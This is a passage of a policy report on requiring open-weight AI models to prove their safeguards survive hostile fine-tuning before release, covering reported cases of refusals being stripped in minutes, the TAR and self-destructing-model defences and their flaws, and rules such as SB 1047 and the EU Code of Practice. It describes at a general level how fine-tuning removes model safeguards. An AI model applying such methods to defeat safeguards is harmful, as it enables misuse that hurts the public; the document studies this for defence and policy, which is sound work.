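# Requiring Proof of Tamper Resistance Before Model Weights Are Released

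## What tamper resistance is and what a release gate would demand

A durability gate is a proposed rule that would let a developer release the weights of an artificial intelligence model with dangerous capabilities only after showing that the model's safeguards survive a stated amount of hostile modification. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Tampering means changing the weights, or the signals that pass between them while the model runs, to defeat a safeguard. Tamper resistance, or durability, is how much tampering a safeguard can withstand.

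Closed models largely avoid this problem because a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut people off. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic did this to accounts that had used its closed Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Nobody can do the same for a model running on a stranger's computer. Microsoft and NVIDIA acknowledge in joint guidance to businesses that the provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" once other people hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

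Open release also has benefits that a flat ban would lose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, mention developers who adapt models to minority languages, users who keep sensitive data on their own machines, and outside researchers who look for flaws. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers of release instead of a choice between open and closed. A durability gate is one way to separate two tiers.

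### Weights, tokens and fine-tuning

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between them. The network reads text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and its basic task is to predict the next token. During training, software compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Each adjustment is called a training step and normally uses a batch of examples. If a batch contains 16 examples of 500 tokens each, one step covers 8,000 tokens and 500 steps cover four million. Larger batches increase the number of tokens without adding steps, which is one reason it matters whether an attacker's budget is measured in steps or tokens.

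Most of the learning happens in pre-training, when developers run enormous quantities of text through the network for weeks or months. Fine-tuning is further training of the resulting model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes. An attacker who downloads the weights can use the same procedure to undo a safeguard, without paying for the pre-training. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and they cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on the outputs of another.

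Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, and it needs enough memory to keep track of them all. Low-rank adapters leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra numbers whose effect is added to theirs. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 16 expresses the change as the product of two thin tables. Together these hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the original. Fine-tuning with adapters can therefore run on much more modest hardware. A safeguard that holds against one method may fail against the other, so a tester has to try both.

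### Three kinds of safeguard

To count for a release gate, a safeguard has to be built into the model's weights. Developers often add separate filters that block harmful requests and answers, but anyone who downloads the model can choose not to run them.

The most familiar built-in safeguard is trained refusal. After pre-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples or human ratings that reward it for declining harmful requests, but the model keeps the knowledge needed to answer them. Unlearning goes further by training the finished model to do badly on a dangerous subject, such as the handling of pathogens, while trying to preserve its ability elsewhere. In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material from the training text before training begins, so that the model never learns it.

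Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of fine-tuning could trivially remove ordinary refusal and unlearning safeguards. Such quick recovery of unlearned knowledge suggests that much of it was never removed from the model.

Filtering training data looks sturdier, since an attacker must teach the model something new rather than uncover knowledge it already has. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can prevent hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also reduce some beneficial abilities. That is encouraging, but a defence ten times more effective than a weak one may still be weak. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) treats reducing dangerous capabilities by curating training data as an open research question.

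Some developers already release models with some abilities weakened. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Such reductions protect the public only as long as users cannot cheaply train the abilities back in.

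### How cheaply refusals come off

In May 2026 the Financial Times stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using freely available software and no specialist hardware. The Irish Times carries its account as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions on topics that the original had refused to discuss. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, also tested altered models with prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, and the models responded.

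The maker of the software told the newspaper that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and download counts don't show how many users meant harm. Still, the practice is plainly common. CBS News found more than 8,000 models under a search term for this kind of alteration on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

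All this is good evidence that an ordinary refusal will not stop anyone who wants to remove it. Whether the answers would help somebody commit a serious crime is a separate question, and much harder to test. The companies' responses focus on that question. Google told the Financial Times that the technique was a known challenge for all open models and pointed to its safety evaluations before launch. A person close to Meta said that the company assesses what its models can do and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Neither claimed that the refusals would last.

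Hosting sites can delete their own copies of a released model, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall the copies people have already stored or passed on. The developer also cannot reliably repair a fault found later, because users can keep running the old version.

### The gate in words

Durability therefore has to be checked before release. Under the gate, the developer may release the weights if no attack within the attack budget raises the model's harmful performance above a set limit, while its useful performance stays above a floor. The attack budget is the amount of training steps, data, compute, money, time or skill that the rule allows the tester playing the attacker to use.

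The elements of a release gate come from research practice. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the weights but limited computing power, and they judge a safeguard by measuring both safety and general capability. A release rule would need to set a minimum for capability. Without one, a developer could pass by overwriting the weights with random noise, which would make the model perfectly tamper-resistant but useless.

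Harmful performance must also be measured, and the right measure depends on the safeguard. For safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, Tamirisa and colleagues count how often those requests succeed after tampering. For safeguards that remove hazardous knowledge, they use 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so a safeguard that held completely would keep the tampered model near that score. The questions test expert knowledge closely related to the hazardous material but avoid the material itself, so a limit on the score would limit only a proxy for danger.

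Without a limit on the attacker's budget, the developer would face an impossible task, because an attacker prepared to spend a large fraction of the original pre-training cost could train a separate model with no safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude such attackers from their study for this reason. The rule-writer must set the budget below that level, and the choice can decide whether a model passes. Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, whereas *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as the training continues.

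The words "no attack" can't be tested literally, because nobody can try every attack. Tamirisa and colleagues used up to 26, including some they added after finding that those attacks had broken earlier versions of the defence. *TamperBench* (2026), a shared set of tests for tamper resistance, covers nine attacks on 21 models. It was a response to what its introduction calls a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation, in which researchers choose different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures. Under any workable rule, a pass would therefore mean that a particular tester failed to break the safeguards with a particular set of attacks, and how much assurance that gives would depend on the tester.

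### Two ways to justify a release

A developer can defend the release of weights on two grounds. One is durability, meaning that the safeguards will withstand any attacker the rule takes into account. The other assumes the safeguards will fail. In a stripped-model test, the developer removes them, trains the model for the harmful task, and shows that even this version is not dangerous enough to matter.

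OpenAI took the second course in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight release since 2019. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on cybersecurity contests that require breaking into a prepared system. The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the level the company classes as "High" for biological risk. If the tuning was as thorough as OpenAI intended, how long the refusals in gpt-oss would last hardly matters for this argument.

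Thinking Machines Lab also ran a worst-case fine-tuning study, on its Inkling models, but asked mainly whether release would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and concluded that this was unlikely. The comparison is reasonable for a model behind the frontier, but each release can raise the baseline for the next, which would not happen with a fixed danger level. Bengio and colleagues warn that increments that look acceptable one at a time can add up to a substantial increase in risk.

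It is easy to run a test that falls short of either justification. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), requires testing open-weight candidates without service-level safeguards, the protections around the company's own website and programming interface. For its most capable models, it also requires documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's red lines. These conditions are serious, but a model without those safeguards may still have its trained refusals, and a tester who leaves them in place could underestimate what a hostile user would get out of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the related point that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot assess the risks of a modified model.

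The two justifications overlap most when the safeguard is the model's lack of dangerous knowledge. The tester must then teach the model the dangerous subject, and a single experiment can serve both purposes. However, a tester applying the gate stops when the budget runs out, while a tester looking for the worst case continues until further training no longer helps. In both cases, an unskilled or half-hearted tester makes the model look safer than it is.

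Most of the disagreement about durability gates is about which justification for release is available. If a model is harmless enough with its safeguards stripped out, its developer does not need durable ones, and requiring them would add a burden for little gain. If the stripped model is dangerous, only durable safeguards can justify release, and ordinary safeguards are not durable. The gate is therefore most useful for the models that are hardest to get through it. Whether someone sees it as a conditional permission or a ban depends on whether they think durable safeguards are within reach.

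The second justification may not hold much longer either. *TamperBench* notes that leading closed-model developers have warned that their systems may be crossing critical misuse thresholds, and that the best open-weight models are only several months behind. If that gap persists, more developers will no longer be able to argue that their models are too weak to enable serious misuse.

### The decisions in order

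Anyone who drafts such a rule has to settle a series of questions, and the early answers constrain the later ones.

1. Which models must pass? The usual device is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability above which extra duties apply. A stripped-model test is the natural way to find out which side of it a model is on.
2. How large is the attack budget, and in what units does the rule state it?
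3. Which harms count, how much harmful performance is too much, and how useful must the model remain?
4. Who plays the attacker, and with which attacks? The rule also needs some way of telling a safeguard that held from a tester who did not try very hard.
5. Does the rule fix only the result, as a performance standard does, or does it prescribe a method such as data filtering, which would make it a technique mandate?
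6. Who examines the evidence and certifies that the model has passed?
7. What happens if nothing passes? The developer might keep the weights and sell monitored access, or the regulator might accept a smaller budget. Alibaba has already chosen to withhold weights without any gate to compel it: Ding and Anderson report that it unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without them.

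## Bills, codes and proposals that come closest to such a gate

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers comes closest to a durability gate in its wording, because it names fine-tuning attacks and makes resistance to them part of the release decision. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 comes second. It did not require durable safeguards as such, but it would have held developers responsible for copies that other people had modified, up to a certain amount of fine-tuning, a limit that works much like an attack budget. Proposals for tiered release come third, since they tie release to demonstrated safety but specify no test. The federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 is further away, because developers would have to submit to testing but not to pass. Neither the European code nor either bill sets a number of training steps, tokens or dollars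 that safeguards must survive before release.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to meet these duties, and the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers dangerous capabilities. Signatories promise safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they plan to release and distribute the model. Jailbreaking means using carefully worded prompts to get around a safeguard, without changing the weights.

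The reference to release matters a great deal for open-weight models, because refusals that are robust enough while a company keeps the weights on its own servers could be nearly worthless once the weights are public. On the company's servers, refusals only have to withstand prompts and whatever fine-tuning the company offers as a service, whereas an attacker can train public weights on anything.

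Signatories also have to test their safety measures under this kind of pressure. How deeply they test depends on how much the case for release relies on those measures. A company that calls its model safe because it refuses dangerous requests must therefore test those refusals against attack, while a company whose model is harmless even without its safeguards can test them less deeply. Testers must also consider how likely a measure is to become less effective in the future. This is hard to judge for open weights because attack methods keep improving after release.

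Signatories use the results to decide whether to proceed. They may do so only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". If the risks are not acceptable, the options include withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Only the first two are of much use for an open release. The Code gives holding back the parameters at the start as an example of a safety measure.

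The Code gives no figure for "sufficiently". Each company sets its own risk tiers and justifies them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The Code's closest equivalent to an attack budget is a requirement that testers be at least as skilled as the "misuse actors" in the scenario they are examining when they use fine-tuning and other methods to find out what the model can do. The budget therefore depends on which actors the company considers. A lone amateur and a well-funded group would lead to very different tests, and a company that wants to publish its model's weights has a reason to choose the amateur.

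For protection against theft of the weights, the Code describes outside attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Those security duties end when the company publishes the weights, and the Code gives no such figures for someone who then downloads them. A later edition could borrow the definition, but spending €1 million on fine-tuning is not equivalent to spending it on breaking into a company, so someone would have to work out what an attacker could achieve with that much fine-tuning.

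Each signatory's report to the AI Office must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers have drawn out everything it can do. If the two estimates differ widely, the case for release depends on the safeguards, and the AI Office should ask how long they last.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must meet the Act's duties in some other way. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. The Code has some reach among developers who publish weights. *Beyond the Binary* notes reports that Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, had committed to it.

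### SB 1047 and its modified copies

The California Legislature passed a stricter rule, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) notes that he highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered.

An early California Legislature draft provided for a "positive safety determination", which a developer would make about its own model and which had to account for later modifications. Another draft let the developer determine whether its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". A determination that covers later modifications resembles a test of the model with its safeguards stripped, because the developer has to consider what the model could do after other people have modified it. Refusals that fine-tuning removes in minutes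 would not help show that the model is safe.

The final text replaced the determination with a duty to take reasonable care. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and it extended the developer's responsibility to every "covered model derivative". These included copies that were unmodified, combined with other software, altered without fine-tuning, or fine-tuned up to a limit.

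Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It then had to take reasonable care to install safeguards that would stop the model and its derivatives from doing so. It could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm.

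Some of the bill's duties, including the duty to be able to shut everything down, applied only to derivatives "controlled by the developer". The bar on release had no such limit and applied to what strangers might do with the model, which makes it the most important part of the bill for open weights.

The bill required the developer's safety plan to explain in detail how its tests assessed the risks of later modification, but it did not prescribe the tests or a result, and it did not require durability. A developer could meet the standard by showing that even a modified copy would be harmless, or could argue that misuse was too unlikely to make the risk unreasonable.

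In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would also have compared the developer's safety plan with those of other developers of similarly powerful models. A developer's lack of durable safeguards would therefore have counted less against it if no leading developer had them.

The bill did address the durability of safeguards after release, through incident reporting. It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident affecting their model. Such incidents included a critical failure of controls "limiting the ability to modify" a model, if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. If someone had removed the safeguards from a dangerous open-weight model and posted the result, the developer might have had to report it to the state attorney general, but copies would already have been circulating.

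### Why the $10 million line works as an attack budget

The bill also defined when a modified model was no longer the original developer's responsibility. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the developer's duties for it.

Suppose a group downloads the weights of a covered model, spends $2 million on fine-tuning, and uses the result to help build a biological weapon. The altered model is a derivative of the original, so the attorney general can ask whether the original developer released its model despite an unreasonable risk. If the group instead fine-tunes with 4 × 10²⁵ operations costing $40 million, it becomes a developer itself and is responsible for the altered model. A prudent company would therefore test its model against attacks too small to make the attacker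 a developer, and worry much less about larger ones. An attack budget similarly separates the attackers a developer must plan for from those it may ignore.

The attacker's budget would have been very large. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10²⁵ cost $30 million, so an attacker could spend well over $10 million before taking over responsibility for the model. That much computing is also 30 per cent of what it took to train the smallest covered model. SB 1047's threshold is therefore close to the budgets of the well-funded attackers whom Tamirisa and colleagues excluded from their study.

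This budget would cover far more training than the hundreds of steps in Tamirisa and colleagues' results. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. For a model with 100 billion weights, 500 steps of 8,000 tokens would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a ten-millionth of the threshold in SB 1047. A developer could hardly have based its case on refusals that lasted through so little training. It would have had to show that the model was not dangerous enough to matter, or that few people with such a large budget would want to misuse it.

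Anyone who borrows this device should first fix an ambiguity in its wording. The final text defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this could mean that only expensive fine-tuning creates a derivative. The developer would then not be responsible for the cheap attacks that strip refusals today, which the drafters can't have intended. The argument above relies on the more sensible reading, that $10 million is the cost of the 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

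Even on that reading, if the cost of 3 × 10²⁵ operations fell below $10 million, a model tuned slightly past that operations limit would be neither a derivative of the old model nor a new covered model. A state agency could have adjusted the operations limit each year from 2027, but the dollar figure would have changed only with inflation.

### Proposals for tiered release

*Beyond the Binary*, published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that developers earn openness "in proportion to demonstrated safety", with stricter conditions for more capable models. National AI safety institutes would develop the risk thresholds and testing methods. A developer might present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that links a precise safety claim to the evidence for it. If a model exceeds the thresholds but has clear scientific value, the developer could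 offer downloads only to verified researchers, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data.

This is a kind of gate, but durable safeguards are only one way to pass it. *Beyond the Binary* discusses tamper-resistant training methods, encryption that lets only authorised users modify a model, and unlearning, and it calls these approaches early-stage and technically demanding. It also acknowledges that some models may become too capable to be released safely at any tier of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them. It specifies no attack budget or limit on harmful performance.

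The case for a common standard is stronger than the details of this one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI tested a worst-case version of gpt-oss before release, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Those models may have been just as safe, but outsiders had to rely on the companies' assurances. DeepSeek has since adopted its own release tiers. Özcan and colleagues concede that researchers have criticised tamper-resistant designs and unlearning for weakening useful abilities or being easy to get round, but they think it is far too early to dismiss them.

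The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a very different bargain. American laboratories would receive antitrust protection so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. A laboratory whose model passed would be obliged to release it, whereas under a durability gate it would only be allowed to.

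Such a scheme would depend heavily on what its evaluations test, and the proposal's security evidence is mostly not about tamper resistance. It cites a US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, against 8 per cent for American reference models. Those figures measure resistance to prompts, and a model could do very well on such a test but still stop refusing after a few minutes of fine-tuning.

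*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets a capability bar above which developers should not publish weights, with no exception for models whose safeguards have proved hard to remove. This is easier to administer than a durability gate because nobody has to certify that a safeguard will last. It also removes one reason to build better safeguards, since they would not make a model above the bar eligible for release. The missing exception matters in practice only if some safeguard could pass a serious test. Otherwise, a durability gate and a capability bar would keep back the same models.

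In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues set out the evidence on open-weight models and leave it to governments to decide whether these models should meet special requirements.

### Testing without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would make it illegal to deploy an advanced AI system unless its developer takes part in a federal testing programme. The definition of "deploy" includes "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system", so publishing weights would count. Like SB 1047, the bill sets its training compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The Department of Energy would run the programme and could demand the code, training data and weights. A developer that did not take part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

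The department would have to test models with methods that match or exceed the jailbreaks it expects in the real world, using attackers as expert as "sophisticated malicious actors". The bill does not mention fine-tuning attacks, but the department could run them if it had the weights.

The bill does not make release depend on the test results. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it had found, and a developer that had cooperated could then publish the weights, whatever the report contained. A gate might come later, because the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, including recommendations on certification and licensing. This approach has some merit as a first step, because the government would learn how long safeguards last before it had to set a threshold, but in the meantime developers could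 still release models that had failed every test.

The bill also has no fine-tuning threshold like SB 1047's. It counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer but does not define how much modification is substantial.

### American policy since 2024

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights instead of restricting their release. President Biden's 2023 executive order had set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Six months later, *Beyond the Binary* found that no enforceable American framework specifically governed open-weight models.

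The federal government has become much more active since then, but mostly towards closed models. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported in August that the resulting framework covers only closed American models with leading abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, and exempts American open-weight models. The exemption is consistent with the agency's advice against restrictions, but it misses an obvious opportunity to do the monitoring. It also means that government testers skip the models whose developers, unlike those of closed models, can't correct a mistake after release.

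Export law has been a less precise tool. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer that lets anyone download its weights could not meet such a condition. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

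Several proposals in Congress would let the government stop a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, which could rule out a successor to SB 1047. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked a few days earlier for mandatory rules based on capability, with evaluation gates before deployment. An evaluation gate could include a test of tamper resistance, but it could equally test only the model as the developer built it.

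A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress sets numerical thresholds for harm rather than tampering. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent threat of killing or badly injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge to halt the model.

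These figures define how bad the outcome must be, but not how much fine-tuning an evaluator should assume would precede it. Anthropic's underlying framework would also leave out some open-weight developers. It would apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, so a smaller company could release the weights of a dangerous model without being covered.

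The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. They say it is unclear what form any legislation will take, and think the states may move faster. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless it passes first.

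## How safeguards are built to survive fine-tuning

Researchers have built tamper-resistant safeguards mainly by training a finished model to resist later training or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They report that their safeguards for large language models withstand about 500 to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, but independent re-tests have broken some of them sooner than reported.

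### Self-destructing models

The idea of training a model to resist retraining goes back at least to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They assumed that the weights of powerful models would eventually reach the public, through open release or through leaks, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. They therefore wanted a last layer of defence inside the weights that would make harmful fine-tuning so hard that an attacker "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model".

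A safeguard can increase the data or the computing an attacker needs to fine-tune a model for a harmful task. To measure the effect on data, the tester fine-tunes the released model on a fixed number of examples of the task, then does the same with a network whose weights are random. The difference between their scores is the head start that the released model gives an attacker. A perfect self-destructing model would give no head start. For computing, the tester sets a target score and compares how much computing each network needs to reach it. Henderson and colleagues tested only the effect on data and accepted that an attacker with plentiful data might learn the task anyway.

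Meta-learned adversarial censoring uses two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the model on the harmful task for several steps. The outer loop then adjusts the original weights to make such fine-tuning less effective, while training the model to stay good at a task the developer wants to keep.

The experiment was small, using BERT-tiny, a miniature language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The useful task was to identify a person's profession, and the "harmful" task was to identify their gender. The researchers replaced all the pronouns with "they", because otherwise even a random network could exceed 90 per cent accuracy after ten examples. They then gave the attacker 50 attempts to find the best fine-tuning settings and repeated the search six times.

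The protected model was barely better as a starting point than random weights, but it could still identify professions. A simpler method without the simulated fine-tuning gave no visible protection, which suggests that the protection came from that step.

Classifying biographies is very different from designing a pathogen. The method also requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might bypass the block by resetting parts of the network, but this would discard some of the expensive pre-training that made the model worth stealing.

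### TAR, step by step

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the two-loop idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights. They call their method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard that doesn't need to be durable. For dangerous knowledge, the researchers trained the model to produce random noise in its internal signals when it processed text on the forbidden subject. This lowered its score on hazardous biology questions to 27.3 per cent, little better than guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised the average score back to 61.6 per cent.

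The second phase tries to keep the knowledge hidden. For biology, it repeats the following cycle 750 times:

1. The software takes the current model and fine-tunes it for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop. It draws on six simulated attackers, who differ in their data and in how large a change they make at each step.
2. At intervals along this run, the software checks how the attacked model handles dangerous-subject text that the attacker did not train on.
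3. It works out which change to the weights would make the attacked model worse at predicting that text. Tracing the effect of each original weight through all 64 steps would be too expensive, so it uses a shortcut and applies the correction for the attacked model directly to the original.
4. It also checks the original model on harmless text and works out which change would preserve its useful abilities.
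5. It combines both corrections, updates the original model and discards the attacked version. This is the outer loop.

The quantity that the outer loop tries to make small is a weighted sum:

total loss = 4 × (tamper-resistance loss after the simulated attack) + 1 × (retain loss)

The retain loss has two terms that preserve the model's useful abilities. The first increases when the model gets worse at predicting harmless text, and the second increases when its internal activations on that text drift from those of the model before tamper-resistance training.

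For the tamper-resistance loss, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried a version of Henderson and colleagues' method, which tried to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. The model learned to produce enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues then switched to rewarding entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its predictions over all possible next tokens. Entropy is highest when the model is guessing blindly. With this reward, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in its 64 steps.

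### What TAR achieved

The main tests used 26 attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity. Each attack normally ran for 500 steps, with 64 examples per step. The researchers varied the data, the training algorithm and the size of the changes, and used both low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning. They ran each attack three times. The figures below are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, and random guessing would score 25.

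| Subject | Hazardous questions, unprotected model | Hazardous questions, TAR before attack | Hazardous questions, TAR after attack (average) | Unrelated subjects, unprotected model | Unrelated subjects, TAR before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

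This was a large improvement on earlier methods. The four other biology safeguards in the comparison ended at between 61.3 and 66.0 per cent after attack, so the attackers had recovered most of what those safeguards hid.

These are averages, but a release gate that requires every attack to fail would depend on the worst result. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance varied against attacks using low-rank adapters or some unusual step sizes. A tester could hardly excuse a failure against adapters, since they take less compute than full fine-tuning.

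The researchers also repaired a known weakness. One type of attack had broken earlier versions of TAR and raised the biology score to 58.7 per cent. After they added a similar attack to those simulated in training, the score fell to 29.7 per cent. This helps a developer who knows which attacks to expect, but it also suggests that the protection depends heavily on which attacks are simulated. A developer who knew the official test attacks could train against those and pass without making the model much safer against others.

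The safeguard lowered scores in unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average, and by 12.6 points in the biology version. Since guessing earns 25 per cent, the biology version lost about 30 per cent of its above-chance performance in those subjects. Giving the tamper-resistance loss a weight of 1 instead of 4 raises the score in other subjects from 54.7 to 62.5 per cent, but it also raises the score on hazardous questions after attack from 35.2 to 39.9 per cent.

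Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its hazardous-biology score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 per cent. But when TAR blocks an attack, the attacked model also loses much of its general ability, so a biologist who fine-tuned it for legitimate work on data containing some of the forbidden material could end up with a damaged model.

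TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. Across five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time on average, against 72.5 per cent for the ordinary refusal-trained model. Before any tampering, the TAR model complied with harmful requests more often than the ordinary model did (31.4 per cent against 14.7). Its score on a ten-point test of conversational ability dropped from 8.1 to 6.3. A tamper-resistance requirement for refusals would have to be very lenient for this model to pass.

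### Why "thousands" of steps became "hundreds"

The first version of the TAR paper claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and it described attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The published version claims hundreds of steps in its abstract. The claim changed after outside researchers led by Xiangyu Qi re-tested the safeguards, as the revised paper explains in an appendix.

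The cause was a software fault. Before fine-tuning, the software shuffles the training examples, and a number called a seed determines their order. Tamirisa and colleagues had set their own seeds, but a component of the Hugging Face software overrode them with a default. As a result, the test attacks presented their examples in orders already used during TAR's training.

With the fault corrected, the researchers repeated a 1,000-step attack five times, shuffling the data differently each time. The safeguard held consistently for the first 500 steps, but after that the outcome depended on the shuffle. If a rule had set the attack budget at 1,000 steps, the same model could have passed or failed depending on the order of the data.

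The appendix corrects a second mistake. The supposedly harmless text used to preserve the model's abilities contained a significant amount of the forbidden material, which left the model open to attacks that used only prompts. The researchers cleaned the data, retrained the models and no longer saw the weakness.

Neither mistake looks like bad faith, and the researchers published the corrections themselves. But careful researchers missed both mistakes until outsiders looked, which is a good reason not to base a release decision solely on a developer's own durability figure.

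Even in the corrected result, models trained with TAR against simulated attacks of only 64 steps withstood attacks of 500. When the researchers compared simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer ones gave longer protection. A developer with more computing power could perhaps make safeguards more durable this way, although Tamirisa and colleagues warn that larger models would also make the method more expensive.

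### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

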